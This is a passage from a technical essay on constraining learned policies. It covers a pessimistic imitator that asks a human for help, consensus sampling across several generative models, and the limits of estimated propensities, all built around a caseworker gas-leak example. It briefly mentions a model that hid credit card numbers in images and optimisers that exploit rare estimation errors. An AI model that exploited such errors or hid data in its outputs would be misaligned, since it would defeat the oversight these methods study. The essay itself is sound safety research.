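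Suppose three plausible models of the caseworkers assign probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 0.3% to sending a letter for a gas leak. The imitator then never sends a letter, escalates 99.7% of the time and asks a caseworker the other 0.3% of the time.

If the true human policy $\mu$ is among the models and has a starting weight of $w$, the chance that it ever drops out of the set is at most $\alpha/w$. While it remains in the set, the imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so for any learned policy $\pi$,

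$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

A policy within a KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore within the same budget relative to the people, and never does anything they would never do. By the same reasoning, a cap on how much density ratios or odds may increase relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. This restores the trusted base distribution assumed in quantilization.

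The guarantee requires a person available to answer. It also requires the true human policy to be exactly one of the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. They tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, with about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left.

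The theoretical guarantee is far weaker than that. It limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. In this example the limit is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the sum couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. There is also no practical way to run the method on a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks could replace the set of models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility.

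*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a version that existing models can run. The algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models assign to that response, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are.

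They tested this with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It declined 37% of prompts at $R=1$ and none at $R=4$. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The two sources that hid nothing were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained language models often overlap very little on long responses, and the method would then decline most of the time.

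Agreement among models also doesn't remove an error they all share. If three language models each assign the forbidden letter a probability of 0.1% because of smoothing, the lowest of the three probabilities is still 0.1%.

A policy tied closely to people may also be unable to do much that people can't. One reader of the LessWrong post doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reinforcement learning, because past rewards, like past behaviour, can't always be extrapolated. Another replied that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since someone might reward a cure for malaria even if they would never take the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance only somewhat above the human level.

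### What estimated propensities can and can't support

Causal inference methods also rely on estimated propensities and can tolerate considerable error in them. With 10,000 records, the condition that McClean and colleagues set for incremental effects allows a typical error of almost 0.1, ignoring constants, which is about 100 times the false support in the gas-leak example.

Such errors have little effect on the estimate there because Kennedy's influence-function estimator corrects for most of them. Suppose the outcome model predicts that sending a letter for a gas leak lowers the repair rate by 50 percentage points. With an estimated propensity of 0.001 and an odds factor of 10, the uncorrected formula assumes letters for 0.99% of leaks, which makes its estimate about 0.5 points too low. The correction compares that propensity with the log, where no gas leak got a letter, and reduces the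 error to about 0.004 points.

But the corrected figure estimates what would happen if the office shifted the caseworkers' true propensities, and under that policy nobody would send a letter. Software that calculates its actions from the estimated propensities would still send letters, so the office would have an accurate forecast of a safer policy than the one it was running.

The tolerance also depends on averaging. The propensity model has to approach the truth as data accumulate, but only on average over the situations in the log, so large errors in rare situations hardly matter. An optimiser, however, searches for situations where an error raises its score, even if they are rare, and situations that never occurred in the log do not count in the average.
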